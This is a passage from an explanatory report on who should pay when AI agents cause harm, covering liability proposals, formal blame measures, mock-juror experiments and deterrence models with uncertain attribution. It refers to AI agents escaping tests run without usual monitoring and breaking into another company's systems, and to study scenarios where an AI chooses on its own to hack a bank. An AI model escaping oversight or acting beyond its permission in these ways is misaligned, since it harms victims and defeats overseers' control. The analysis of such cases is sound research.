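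A bond is money that someone deposits before the agent starts work and loses if the agent does harm. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares this to the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings and that limited the owner's liability. A £10,000 bond would give the gym something even if the owner vanished. It would mainly affect the behaviour of the person who deposited the money, unless the agent needed the bond to keep operating. If the bond also limited the owner's liability, it would shield the owner from responsibility, as critics fear, so a known owner should remain liable for any loss the bond doesn't cover.

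Lopez favours a credit system for AI agents. A poor record could restrain even an agent that lacks consciousness or fear, as long as its goals depended on future dealings with people who checked the record. But a sanctioned agent could copy itself and start again under a new name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests permanent identifiers, records of which agent created which, and a probationary period for new agents. These would make it harder to start again, but only if most businesses refused to deal with unregistered agents. A credit record could therefore discipline agents that rely on trade, but it would do little about the kind that broke into Taiwan's government systems, because the suspects there are human hackers who didn't need anyone to trust them.

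### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who pays or answers | What must be proved | If the source is never identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for advanced AI development | Developer or its insurer | The developer's system caused the harm | The victim bears the loss |
| Rhode Island bill | Developer, if the user and any company that modified the model are innocent | The conduct would be wrongful in a human, and the others neither intended nor could have foreseen it | The victim bears the loss, and may do so if only the user is missing |
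| Easier proof of negligence | Developer, if the jury finds it careless | The model acted much as a human wrongdoer would, or clearly failed to meet legitimate expectations of safety | The victim bears the loss |
| Legal duties for AI systems | The company that gave the system its task | The system breached a duty while carrying out that task | The victim bears the loss |
| Failure-to-prevent offence | The convicted company, through criminal penalties | The defendant's system caused serious harm; the company must prove reasonable precautions | No prosecution |
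| Conditional immunity | The victim, or the professional who used the system | The developer met the audit or disclosure conditions | The victim bears the loss |
| No-fault fund | The industry, through a levy | An AI system caused a covered type of harm | The fund pays if there is evidence that AI was involved |
| Blank check | The person who vouched for the system | That person's system did the harm | Nobody answers |
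| Limited personhood with a bond | The agent's bond, plus the owner if known | The registered agent did the harm | The bond pays if only the owner is unknown; nothing if the agent is unknown |

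## How formal measures and mock jurors divide blame

A jury that finds an operator, a developer and a victim all at fault has to assign each a percentage of the blame, and the law has no formula for this. Computer scientists have proposed measures that look as if they could supply one. Psychologists and legal researchers have run experiments in which people judge invented incidents, and the results suggest how jurors divide blame without a formula.

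### Degrees of responsibility

The causal test that Porter and colleagues adopt cannot rank the parties in the gym example. *Responsibility and Blame*, a 2004 paper by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, proposed a way to grade causes. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that factor alone to decide the outcome. Anything that is not a cause gets 0.

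The main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

Suppose the gym's software has two flaws, an open administrator page and a password that someone posted online. Two agents delete the same reservation at the same moment, one through each route. Closing the page alone would not have saved the reservation, because the other agent had the password. The page becomes decisive only if one other thing changes, so *k* is 1 and the page has a degree of 1/2, as does the password.

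Now suppose there was one agent and two safeguards: the operator's block on administrator pages and the software firm's login check. Both failed, but either one would have prevented the damage if it had worked, with nothing else changed. So *k* is 0 for both, and each failure has a degree of 1.

The two degrees add up to 1 for the open routes and 2 for the failed safeguards. In the 6–5 election, the degrees add up to 6. The total can also be less than 1. If the agent using the page got there first, the password was not a cause and scores 0. The page then scores 1/2, unless the analyst is willing to imagine the second agent trying a valid password and somehow failing, in which case the page scores 1.

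These degrees are therefore not shares of damages. A court that applied them to a £100,000 loss in the safeguards case would order £200,000 in payments. It could scale them down to add up to 100%, but then each party would bear 50% in both cases, which would erase the difference the measure was designed to record.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains that Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is meant for comparing factors across different situations, whereas dividing a loss requires comparing the parties within one situation. For that, the paper uses the Shapley value, a standard method for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it.

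Suppose the damage would have been avoided if the software firm had issued a fix and either the gym or its IT contractor had installed it, but none of them acted. It takes only one change, another party acting, to make each party's failure decisive. All three therefore have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though the firm's fix was essential and either of the other two could have installed it. The Shapley value is calculated by having the parties act one after another, in each of the six possible orders, and crediting the party whose action is the one that prevents the damage. That is the firm in four orders, and the gym and the contractor in one each, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which add up to 1.

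Even these shares measure only the power to prevent the harm. If the firm could not have discovered the flaw and the gym ignored three warnings about its software, a jury would probably reverse the order and blame the gym more. Chockler and Halpern likewise leave out each person's intentions and alternatives, but acknowledge that moral questions require both.

A second measure, the degree of blame, accounts for what a person knew. It is the degree of responsibility she should have expected her act to have, averaged over the situations she considered possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each rifle was equally likely to be the loaded one, each man has a degree of blame of 1/10.

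The result depends on which beliefs go into the calculation. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is 0 given what he believed, but high given what he could have read in the medical literature. OpenAI's decision to resume its tests on 7 July raises the same issue. The formula can show how much the company's blame depends on what its staff should have known by then, but a court would still have to decide what they should have known.

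Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, notes that the degree of responsibility matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. People also respond to things this measure omits. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined definition of causation that accounts for what is normal or typical, because people see unusual events as more important causes. This matters for AI agents because nobody has settled what counts as normal behaviour for them.

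### Searching for a coherent verdict

In *Attributing Responsibility in AI-Induced Incidents*, the engineers Ge and Zhu (2024) try to include the moral considerations that causal measures leave out. They start from reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which people compare their judgments about particular cases with general principles and revise both until they fit together. Ge and Zhu turn this method into a calculation and illustrate it with a doctor who follows an AI system's mistaken diagnosis.

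The analyst first lists claims about who is responsible, along with the denial of each claim. The candidates may include the AI system. She then adds facts, moral principles, comparisons with similar cases and objections. She links claims that support each other or conflict, and gives each link a weight. A supporting link is satisfied if she accepts both claims or rejects both, and a conflicting link if she accepts exactly one. The best verdict satisfies the links with the greatest total weight. Finding it exactly is too slow for large networks of claims, so a program approximates it. The program gives each claim a starting level of belief between −1 and 1, then repeatedly adjusts each level based on the linked claims until the levels settle. It accepts the claims that end above zero.

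The result is a list of accepted claims, so anyone who disputes the verdict can see which reasons support it. It does not contain percentages, however, and the method has a more serious limitation. Take three claims about the gym:

- The operator should answer for the damage.
- The developer should answer for the damage.
- The operator saw its agent open administrator pages during testing.

The claim about testing supports the claim against the operator and conflicts with the claim against the developer, and the claims against the two companies conflict with each other. Accepting the claim about testing and blaming only the operator satisfies all three links. Blaming only the developer and denying that the operator saw anything also satisfies them. In every such network, reversing all the answers satisfies the same links, because it doesn't change which claims share an answer.

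The starting levels of belief therefore determine whether the method reaches a verdict or its opposite. Ge and Zhu would set them partly by statistical tests and partly from the views of the people involved, and they emphasise that different levels can lead to different verdicts. If the operator and the developer each supplied their own starting levels, each might get a coherent result that blamed the other. The method is useful for finding inconsistencies in one person's reasoning, but it cannot settle a dispute between people who start from different beliefs.

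### A bank hack with and without a developer

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of how people in Britain and the United States judge such cases. One study had 50 participants and the other four had about 160 each. Participants read that an AI system had hacked hundreds of accounts at a bank after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party.

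The researchers varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version Brown ordered it to break into the bank. In another he asked it only to "generate money quickly", and it chose hacking as the method. In a third he merely mentioned that he needed funds for a political campaign, and the AI decided on its own to seek money and power. Later studies added the developer, or described the AI as two components: a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The average blame ratings were as follows:

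| What participants read | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | Not mentioned |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
| AI chooses both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 | Not mentioned |
| User orders the hack, developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chooses to hack, developer had skipped adequate tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
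| AI chooses to hack, and has two components | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | Not mentioned |

People blamed the user most when he ordered the crime and the AI more when it chose the crime itself. Giving the AI its own goal as well made no difference. The user's rating was still 49 when he had only talked about his plans, so a score near 50 does not mean half the blame. The ratings, like the formal degrees, are not shares, and they add up to 186 in the version where the developer had skipped tests.

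Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that the AI asked for money and Brown chose to hack the bank. People blamed the human more than the AI in both roles. They rated Brown's blame at 94 for choosing to hack the bank, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. For making the vague request, they rated Brown's blame at 50 and the AI's at 26.

When the AI had chosen to hack, mentioning a negligent developer lowered the user's blame from 50 to 36. The AI's blame fell only from 74 to 68, which could be chance. When the user had ordered the hack, mentioning the developer made no difference to the user's blame. This is weak evidence that people let one human's fault excuse another human but not the machine, because a direct test did not show that the user's rating fell by significantly more than the AI's. The comparison also uses different participants who read slightly different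 stories. For instance, the version with the developer added that the user had gone shopping while the AI worked, and left out his political plans.

Describing the AI as two components lowered the user's blame further, to 28, although he had done the same thing. A lawyer defending a user could presumably reduce the user's blame somewhat by explaining to the jury how an agent works.

Carro and Lagnado think their findings conflict with the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still held the developer responsible when the AI had acted on its own. But Matthias argued that blaming anyone would be unjust, not that people wouldn't do it. The finding also fits the reply to him, since this developer had skipped tests that experts in the story said could have predicted the failure.

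### When the AI cannot pay

Jurors, unlike the participants in those studies, have to make their percentages add up to 100. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) imposed that limit in an experiment they reported in November. They recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree and trained them to recognise legally relevant fault with a simplified version of the negligence test. Each participant judged two of four scenarios, in each of which the victim had lost $100,000 and was suing both the user and the company that built and ran the AI:

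- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan cloned an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them an AI system, and shared the recordings. A scammer used one to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with kidney disease ignored an AI system's advice to see a doctor and followed a friend's suggestion to fast.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long passages for other people. The author lost his book deal.
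- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website. It deleted a neighbour's business records from the server they shared.

In the first phase, participants could assign fault to the victim, the company, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 participants whose two responses both passed a comprehension check, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. The AI received some fault in 9.5% of valid responses about the weight-loss plan, 15.6% about the fake kidnapping, 37.1% about the data loss and 39.6% about the leaked manuscript. The researchers had written the scenarios so that the company's product contributed to the harm only in the last two.

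In the second phase, participants learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they divided the blame again without it. In the leaked manuscript case, three people had each given 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI, but their second divisions differed. One moved the AI's whole share to the company, raising it to 55%. Another scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, to 12% for the author, 47% for the company and 41% for the editor. The third lowered the company's share to 30% and raised the author's to 25% and the editor's to 45%.

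Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" when any of this blame moves to someone other than the company. Of the 97 valid responses that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved some of its share elsewhere. Of these, 31 moved it to the user alone, 23 to the victim alone, and 17 to both. This count assumes that the company should answer for everything its AI does, so it includes people who only scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. If scaling up does not count as leakage, the figure falls to 26 of 95 responses (27%), excluding two because they had put all the blame on the AI.

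The 27% is the better measure of people who actively shifted blame away from the company. American courts usually divide the share of a party that cannot pay in proportion to the others' fault, so scaling up the remaining shares is natural. Some people may also have changed their answers because they reconsidered, but it is unclear how many, since no group divided the blame a second time with the AI still on the list.

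The leakage could cost victims a lot of money. Suppose the editor has no money. If each defendant owes only its own share, the author would receive $30,000 under the third participant's figures, compared with $55,000 if the company had absorbed the AI's share. Under joint and several liability, which can make one defendant pay both defendants' shares, he would receive $75,000 instead of $90,000. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who employ generative AI carelessly. It would protect victims when blame moves to a user who cannot pay, but not when blame moves to the victims themselves.

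### Liability cliffs

A liability cliff is a percentage of fault at which the amount someone pays or receives changes sharply. Under one American rule, a victim who is 49% at fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $51,000, but a victim who is 50% at fault gets nothing. A juror who thinks the second result is unfair could quietly lower the victim's share of the fault to 49%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested for this in the third phase of their experiment. They randomly assigned about two-thirds of the participants to learn a rule with a cliff and the rest to learn rules without one. Everyone then divided the blame again, using an on-screen calculator that showed who would pay what. Two of the four cliff rules cut off the victim's compensation, one at any fault and the other at 50%. The other two also made the company liable for the user's share, one if the company had any fault and the other if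 it had at least 51%.

Few responses moved from one side of a cliff to the other, whether people had learned about the cliff (10 of 258) or not (3 of 131). None of the four rules alone had a statistically clear effect, but together they increased the proportion of findings on the victim's side of the cliff by 3.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 7.6 points.

Participants who crossed the threshold and gave reasons did not mention the money. One lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, assuming that the company had promised to keep users' data safe, though the scenario mentioned no such promise.

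Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors are unlikely to invent fault to make a rich company pay. They may be right, but many participants had little reason to try. For the rule that bars victims from compensation if they are at all at fault, only 23% of responses started in the range the researchers had chosen as suitable for the test. For the 51% rule, the margin of error includes an increase of almost 15 points, so the effect could still be substantial.

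### Whether blaming the AI is scapegoating

Some mock jurors' answers fit the criticism that blaming an AI system is scapegoating, a way of excusing the people who built and used it. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data and none to the company, which the juror said "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Carro and Lagnado also cite earlier work by Minjoo Joo, who found that seeing a mind in an AI system leads people to blame it more and hold the human involved less accountable.

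Other answers are harder to dismiss. A different juror gave the AI 35% of the fault for the same deletion, but explained that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. Several participants applied the test of reasonable care to the AI much as they would to a person. They did not seem to be assuming that the AI had a mind. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants how far the AI systems they use can plan, control themselves and feel pain or pleasure, and the answers were at most weakly related to how much fault they gave the AI.

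Carro and Lagnado's participants gave a negligent developer a blame rating of 82 and the AI 68, which suggests that people don't blame the AI only to spare the company. But they used separate scales, so blaming the AI didn't require lowering anyone else's rating. When jurors have 100 points to divide, every point for the AI reduces someone else's share, so blaming it can shield the company even if nobody intends that. Real courts leave the AI off the verdict form, but this only partly solves the problem because some of the blame then moves to the victim or the user.

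### What written scenarios leave out

Real jurors hear witnesses and rival experts, follow a judge's instructions and have to persuade one another. Discussion might correct a juror who has invented a promise by the company, or it might spread the mistake. The participants in these experiments decided alone, from a few paragraphs, and knew that nobody would pay. Nguyen and colleagues' sample was also unlike a jury because participants needed a degree and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up.

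The scenarios also remove most doubt about attribution. In Carro and Lagnado's story, investigators have already confirmed what the AI did. Hugging Face could not have said the same about OpenAI's models on 16 July. Only the fake kidnapping leaves the source open, since the police could not tell whether the scammer had used the AI recording or one made with ordinary software. In one of the two groups that judged it, 44 of 52 responses gave the company no fault in the second phase, but the researchers had told participants that there was no evidence against the company's tool. Jurors in a real case might hear one expert trace the recording to the company and another deny it. Neither experiment measured how people divide blame when the evidence conflicts.

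## Deterrence models for a culprit who may be misidentified

A court can wait for evidence from both sides before it decides who pays, but a threat deters people only if they know about it before they act. The two main weaknesses of such threats are that people may not believe anyone will carry them out and that the response may hit the wrong party. The usual remedy for the first weakness makes the second worse.

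### Why costly threats need commitment

In 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced a policy of "massive retaliation", under which the United States would answer even minor aggression against its allies with general nuclear war. The threat was hard to believe. If the Soviet Union had seized an ally's territory, an American president would have had to either accept the loss or start a war that would also destroy the United States. Soviet leaders could guess that the president would accept the loss.

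The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a government could solve this problem by giving up the choice. According to *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025), Schelling wanted threats to leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". The purest example is an imaginary doomsday machine that would automatically destroy humanity in response to an attack, which no leader would choose to do. A milder method is to station a few soldiers on an ally's territory. They could not stop an invasion, but their deaths would make it hard for their government to stay out of the war.

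Schelling also described threats that leave something to chance. A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can move its forces close to the enemy's, which creates a risk that war will start by accident. Suppose the government would accept a 2% risk of nuclear war to protect an ally, but not the certainty of one. The enemy won't believe a threat to start the war deliberately, but it may believe that the government will keep running the risk, and may back down to end that risk.

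Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to show that they mean a threat. They can tie their hands by creating penalties that they will suffer only if they back down. His main example is audience costs, which the public at home imposes on a leader who breaks a promise. Leaders can also sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops, whether or not they later fight. A contract that fines any gym for readmitting a banned operator ties the gyms' hands. Money spent on a team to investigate break-ins is a sunk cost, which shows that the gyms care about break-ins but does not make backing down more expensive. Martin (2010) explains in *International Institutions* that tying hands is a form of commitment and sinking costs a form of signalling.

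In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they tie their hands (making it costly to back down later) or sink costs (incurring them up front). They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two types of cost: those incurred in instalments, and those a party can partly recover by carrying out the threat. In Quek's experiments, all four types made threats more credible when the costs were high, but only recoverable costs also did so when they were low.

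A response fixed in advance also follows a false alarm. A doomsday machine would react to a faulty sensor as it would to an attack, and an audience that punishes leaders for backing down may not accept doubtful evidence as an excuse. Reiter argues that governments understand this and rarely tie their hands, because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. Schelling and others interpreted the Cuban Missile Crisis and the American garrison in West Berlin as cases of tied hands, but Reiter disputes this. If he is right, the Cold War offers much less evidence for fixed responses than is commonly thought.

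### A defender who cannot be sure who attacked

Most of this work assumed that everyone would know who had attacked. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, drop that assumption. Their model has one defender and any number of possible attackers, and proceeds as follows:

1. Chance gives one attacker an opportunity, or gives nobody one.
2. An attacker with an opportunity decides whether to use it. Only that attacker knows how much it would gain.
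3. The defender receives a signal, meaning all the evidence it has about whether an attack took place and who was behind it. The signal can be wrong.
4. The defender decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

An attacker gains *x* from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender loses *K* if someone attacks it. Retaliating against the guilty party gives the defender a benefit, *y*, perhaps because this stops an ongoing attack or discourages later ones. If the defender retaliates against an innocent party, it gets the same benefit but also loses 1. Since *y* is always less than 1, retaliating against the wrong party leaves the defender worse off than doing nothing. Since *y* is also less than *K*, the defender would rather avoid an attack than suffer one and retaliate correctly.

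The defender retaliates against a party if the probability that it is guilty exceeds 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.4, the defender has to be more than 60% sure. An attacker attacks if its gain exceeds the amount by which attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. The booking operator deciding whether to install access controls faced the same calculation. In equilibrium, each party responds as well as it can to what the others do, and what the defender believes about how often each attacker attacks is correct.

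The signal can fail in three ways, and Baliga and colleagues give a real case of each:

- **False alarm.** In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database. The intruders were hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired to run a test.
- **Detection failure.** For more than a year, Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage for damage to their nuclear centrifuges. The cause was Stuxnet, a piece of malicious software.
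- **Misidentification.** In 1998 American investigators blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic came from. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

On 16 July, when the traffic pointed to Modal's customer, Hugging Face's position was closest to the third type, although the company had not yet accused anyone.

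Baliga and colleagues also assume that a defender who is sure of the culprit will want to retaliate. That does not hold for Hugging Face, which has known the culprit since 20 July and has chosen not to sue. The Stimson Center (2025) considers cyber deterrence mainly a matter of political resolve, not technology, and points out that only governments can impose sanctions. Better attribution would therefore do little for a victim who would rather not respond. The model addresses mistakes by a defender willing to retaliate, and the credibility problem that concerned Schelling is an additional problem.

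### How one attacker emboldens the others

In this invented example, A causes an incident in 6% of periods and B in 2%, never both in the same period. The defender notices every incident and has no false alarms, but its signal identifies the right source only 80% of the time. The table shows what happens to a signal that identifies B as the source if A's rate doubles while B's behaviour stays the same.

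| | A causes incidents in 6% of periods | A causes incidents in 12% of periods |
|---|---|---|
| B did it and the signal names B | 1.6% of periods | 1.6% of periods |
| A did it and the signal names B | 1.2% of periods | 2.4% of periods |
| Chance that a signal naming B is right | 57% | 40% |

A defender that acts only when it is more than 50% sure will punish B in the first case but not in the second. B's chance of punishment after causing an incident therefore falls from 80% to zero, although the quality of the evidence has not changed. B can now take opportunities that were not worth the risk before.

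B's rate will stop rising at 3%, however, because a signal naming B is then right half the time, and any further increase would give the defender a reason to punish B again. This is roughly why the model has only one equilibrium. Many models of crime waves have several, because more crime overstretches the police and a high crime rate can therefore sustain itself. Suspicion in this model depends instead on each attacker's rate relative to the others'. If A and B both doubled their original rates, a signal naming B would still be right 57% of the time, and B would face as much punishment as before.

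Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot deter its opponents one at a time. If a policy targets only the most aggressive attacker, others can attack while suspicion falls on that attacker, and their attacks then make it look less suspicious. "Anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia," Baliga says in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018).

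Attackers can also create such confusion on purpose. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. When Baliga and colleagues let one attacker imitate another in their model, attackers preferred to imitate parties that attack often and parties whose own attacks are easy to recognise. By that logic, hackers like those suspected in Taiwan could use the public record of OpenAI's escaped agents to leave similar traces, in the hope that investigators would suspect OpenAI first.

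### When better attribution weakens deterrence

One might expect any improvement in attribution to strengthen deterrence. Baliga and colleagues show that four kinds always do, or at least never weaken it:

- detecting attacks that the defender used to miss, if the new evidence does not lead it to punish anyone else
- detecting more attacks in general, if identification is unaffected
- reducing false alarms, so that each alarm is stronger evidence of an attack
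- no longer detecting attacks that the defender could not pin on the right attacker anyway

Detecting an attack can weaken deterrence if the defender cannot tell who carried it out. The attacker goes unpunished, and the evidence against everyone else becomes less clear. If attacks by teenagers look like attacks by Iraq, the United States may hesitate to respond when Iraq really does attack. Iraq would be easier to deter if the teenagers' attacks went unnoticed.

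Two other kinds of improvement can backfire. The first is detecting more attacks without being able to tell who carried them out. In a hypothetical example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. Better sensors then detect all of them, but the newly detected ones look like Saudi attacks. Iran can therefore no longer be 75% sure that an attack that looks Saudi is Saudi, so it stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which then attacks at every opportunity. The additional Saudi attacks weaken the evidence against Israel, which had barely met the 75% standard. Iran stops retaliating against Israel too, and both countries attack whenever they can.

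Better alarms at companies like Hugging Face could weaken the evidence against a firm that really had attacked someone if they trace an intrusion only to the last machine in the chain. They would catch more intrusions by escaped agents but attribute many of them to firms like Modal's customer.

The second is to refine evidence that was already good enough to act on. Suppose the United States has an alarm that goes off in 75% of periods when North Korea attacks and 25% of periods when it doesn't. The United States retaliates if it is more than 50% sure that North Korea attacked, and North Korea gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks in 25% of periods, so exactly half of the alarms are correct. The United States retaliates after two-thirds of the alarms, just enough to leave North Korea no better off attacking than holding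 back.

Now suppose American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and can find it in a quarter of its attacks. The code is conclusive evidence, but an ordinary alarm without it becomes less convincing, because a real attack might have contained the code. If North Korea kept attacking at the old rate of 25%, an ordinary alarm would be right only 40% of the time, and the United States would ignore it. Analysts find the code too rarely for it to deter North Korea by itself, so North Korea's rate of attack rises to 33%.

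Agent identifiers could have the same effect. If OpenAI marked all its agents' requests, a victim might reasonably take an unmarked intrusion as a sign that OpenAI was not involved. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably have lost the mark on the way, so its absence would have made OpenAI look innocent.

### What to promise in advance

This second kind of failure happens because the defender decides how to respond after seeing the evidence. Suppose that, before it learned about the code, the United States could bind itself to retaliate after slightly more than two-thirds of alarms. North Korea would then stop attacking. But every alarm would be false, and the United States would retaliate against an innocent North Korea in about 17% of periods, up from 12.5% without the commitment. A committed defender also benefits from better evidence. Because the code would sometimes expose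 an attacker with certainty, the United States can deter North Korea by responding to just over a third of ordinary alarms, which halves mistaken retaliation to about 8% of periods.

Baliga and colleagues prove a general version of the first result. If the defender can commit to a policy in advance, no attacker attacks more often than it would without that commitment, and for each attacker there is at least one signal after which the defender retaliates against it at least as much. But the best policy does not necessarily promise more retaliation after every signal.

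In their example, the defender may receive strong evidence of an attack or ambiguous evidence that is equally likely whether or not anyone has attacked. If the defender cannot commit to a response in advance, it retaliates half the time after either kind, because attacks are so common that even ambiguous evidence accompanies a real attack half the time. If it can commit, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after ambiguous evidence. The stronger response deters the less valuable attacks, so ambiguous evidence then usually appears when no one has attacked. Retaliating after ambiguous evidence would deter no one, because attacking does not make such evidence more likely.

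The commitment should also focus on the attackers who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. An attacker is easy to deter if its attacks are easy to attribute or if a slightly greater risk of punishment would change its decision. This counts against a proposal by the security writers Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory. The location of a server is weak evidence of who used it, as the teenagers' attack through Abu Dhabi showed.

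For AI-caused incidents, this suggests basing a fixed response on a combination of several independent pieces of evidence. The storage account and server name that OpenAI and Hugging Face both had in their records would be a reasonable basis, but the address the traffic came from would not. Requiring such evidence could delay the response, since the two companies did not compare their records until a week after the intrusion ended.

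In the model, adding a harsher sanction to the defender's options never weakens deterrence, but adding a milder one can, because a defender who is unsure who the culprit is may be tempted to use it instead of the harsh one. If the gyms could send a warning letter, they might never impose the year-long ban. This result should not carry much weight in choosing penalties for companies, because the model counts only the harm a mistake does to the party that retaliates. It leaves out the harm to a wrongly punished operator, which is much greater from a ban than from a letter.

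### Claims of strength that cost nothing

Governments often announce that they can hit back hard, but they rarely prove it, because revealing a cyberweapon lets the other side repair the flaw it exploits. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, study whether such announcements deter anyone. Their model has one attacker and a defender who may be strong or weak. The defender can claim to be either without penalty. The attacker hears the claim and decides whether to attack. The defender then gets unreliable evidence about whether an attack took place.

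Welburn and colleagues find no equilibrium in which the defender always tells the truth. If attackers believed every claim of strength, for example, a weak defender would often want to claim it too. A claim can still carry some information if strong defenders always make it and weak ones make it only sometimes. With one set of invented values, the probability of attack is 77.2% when attackers ignore the claims and 71.5% when the claims are partly informative. Attribution errors also mean that every equilibrium includes some attacks when the attacker does not already know how strong the defender is.

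With other values, the defender gains slightly by encouraging attacks. The probability of attack rises from 26.0% to 72.9%, but the defender's average loss falls from 0.260 to 0.249, on a scale where an attack without retaliation is a loss of 1. The loss falls because more frequent attacks mean fewer mistaken retaliations, and because the extra attacks come mostly when the defender is strong and benefits most from retaliating. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (2022), a later version of the paper, has the same main findings.

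Recommending this to a company that hosts other people's data would be a mistake, because the gain is tiny and depends on the values chosen, and the calculation leaves out everyone except the attacker and the defender. The more useful finding is that a threat the defender can make without giving anything up deters only a little at best. A public statement that a company will respond firmly to the next intrusion deters less than a contract that obliges it to do so.

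### Deciding by vote

Several victims might prefer to decide on a response together, so that one member's mistake does not trigger retaliation. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models a coalition of four states that retaliates if enough members vote to do so. Each member is more likely to vote for retaliation after a real attack than when the suspect has done nothing.

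The results below are for one of Aambø's cases, in which each member votes for retaliation 60% of the time after a real attack and 20% of the time otherwise.

| Rule | Retaliation after a real attack | Retaliation against an innocent suspect |
|---|---|---|
| One designated member decides | 60% | 20% |
| Any one vote is enough | 97% | 59% |
| Two votes | 82% | 18% |
| Three votes | 48% | 3% |
| All four votes | 13% | 0.2% |

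Requiring more votes reduces mistaken retaliation but lets more attackers escape. Aambø looks for the rule with the largest gap between the rates of correct and mistaken retaliation, which here is two votes out of four. Across 13 sets of probabilities, that rule retaliates after an average of 92% of real attacks and in 12% of cases where the suspect is innocent. Leaving the decision to one member has the worst average results. Aambø's measure treats a missed attack and a mistaken retaliation as equally bad, so three votes might be better if a mistaken retaliation could start a war or close a small company.

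Voting helps if the members make independent errors, an assumption Aambø acknowledges is unrealistic. If four companies had voted in July on whether to block Modal's customer, and all four had looked at the same traffic records, they would probably have made the same mistake, and four votes would have been no safer than one. A coalition would do better to require different kinds of evidence, such as the victim's logs, the cloud provider's customer records and the developer's transcripts, than to collect more opinions on one set of logs.

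### Deterring carelessness

Aambø counts retaliation for an accident as a mistake, because the other side did not mean to attack. Baliga's and Welburn's models also assume a deliberate attacker, who weighs the gain from an attack against the expected punishment. The hackers suspected in the Taiwan case fit that assumption, but OpenAI does not. Nobody there decided to attack Hugging Face, so there was no decision that a threat of retaliation could have changed.

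A threat can change how much care people take beforehand. OpenAI, for example, decided to run its tests without its usual monitoring. The models can cover such decisions if "attacking" means skipping a precaution and the gain is the money or time saved. A careless laboratory can then hide behind a more careless one, just as B hides behind A. If one developer's agents escape often, investigators will tend to suspect that developer first, and its competitors will have less reason to pay for secure test environments.

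Carelessness is much harder to deter than deliberate wrongdoing, however, because it only sometimes causes an incident and careful companies have accidents too. Suppose an operator's agent breaks into someone's system in 10% of years without an access control that costs £20,000 a year, and in 5% with it. Investigators correctly trace 80% of break-ins and never blame the wrong operator. The control reduces the operator's chance of a penalty from 8% to 4%, so the penalty has to exceed £500,000 to make the control worth buying. A hacker who stands to gain £20,000 from a deliberate break-in faces an 80% chance of a penalty, so a penalty above £25,000 is enough to deter them.

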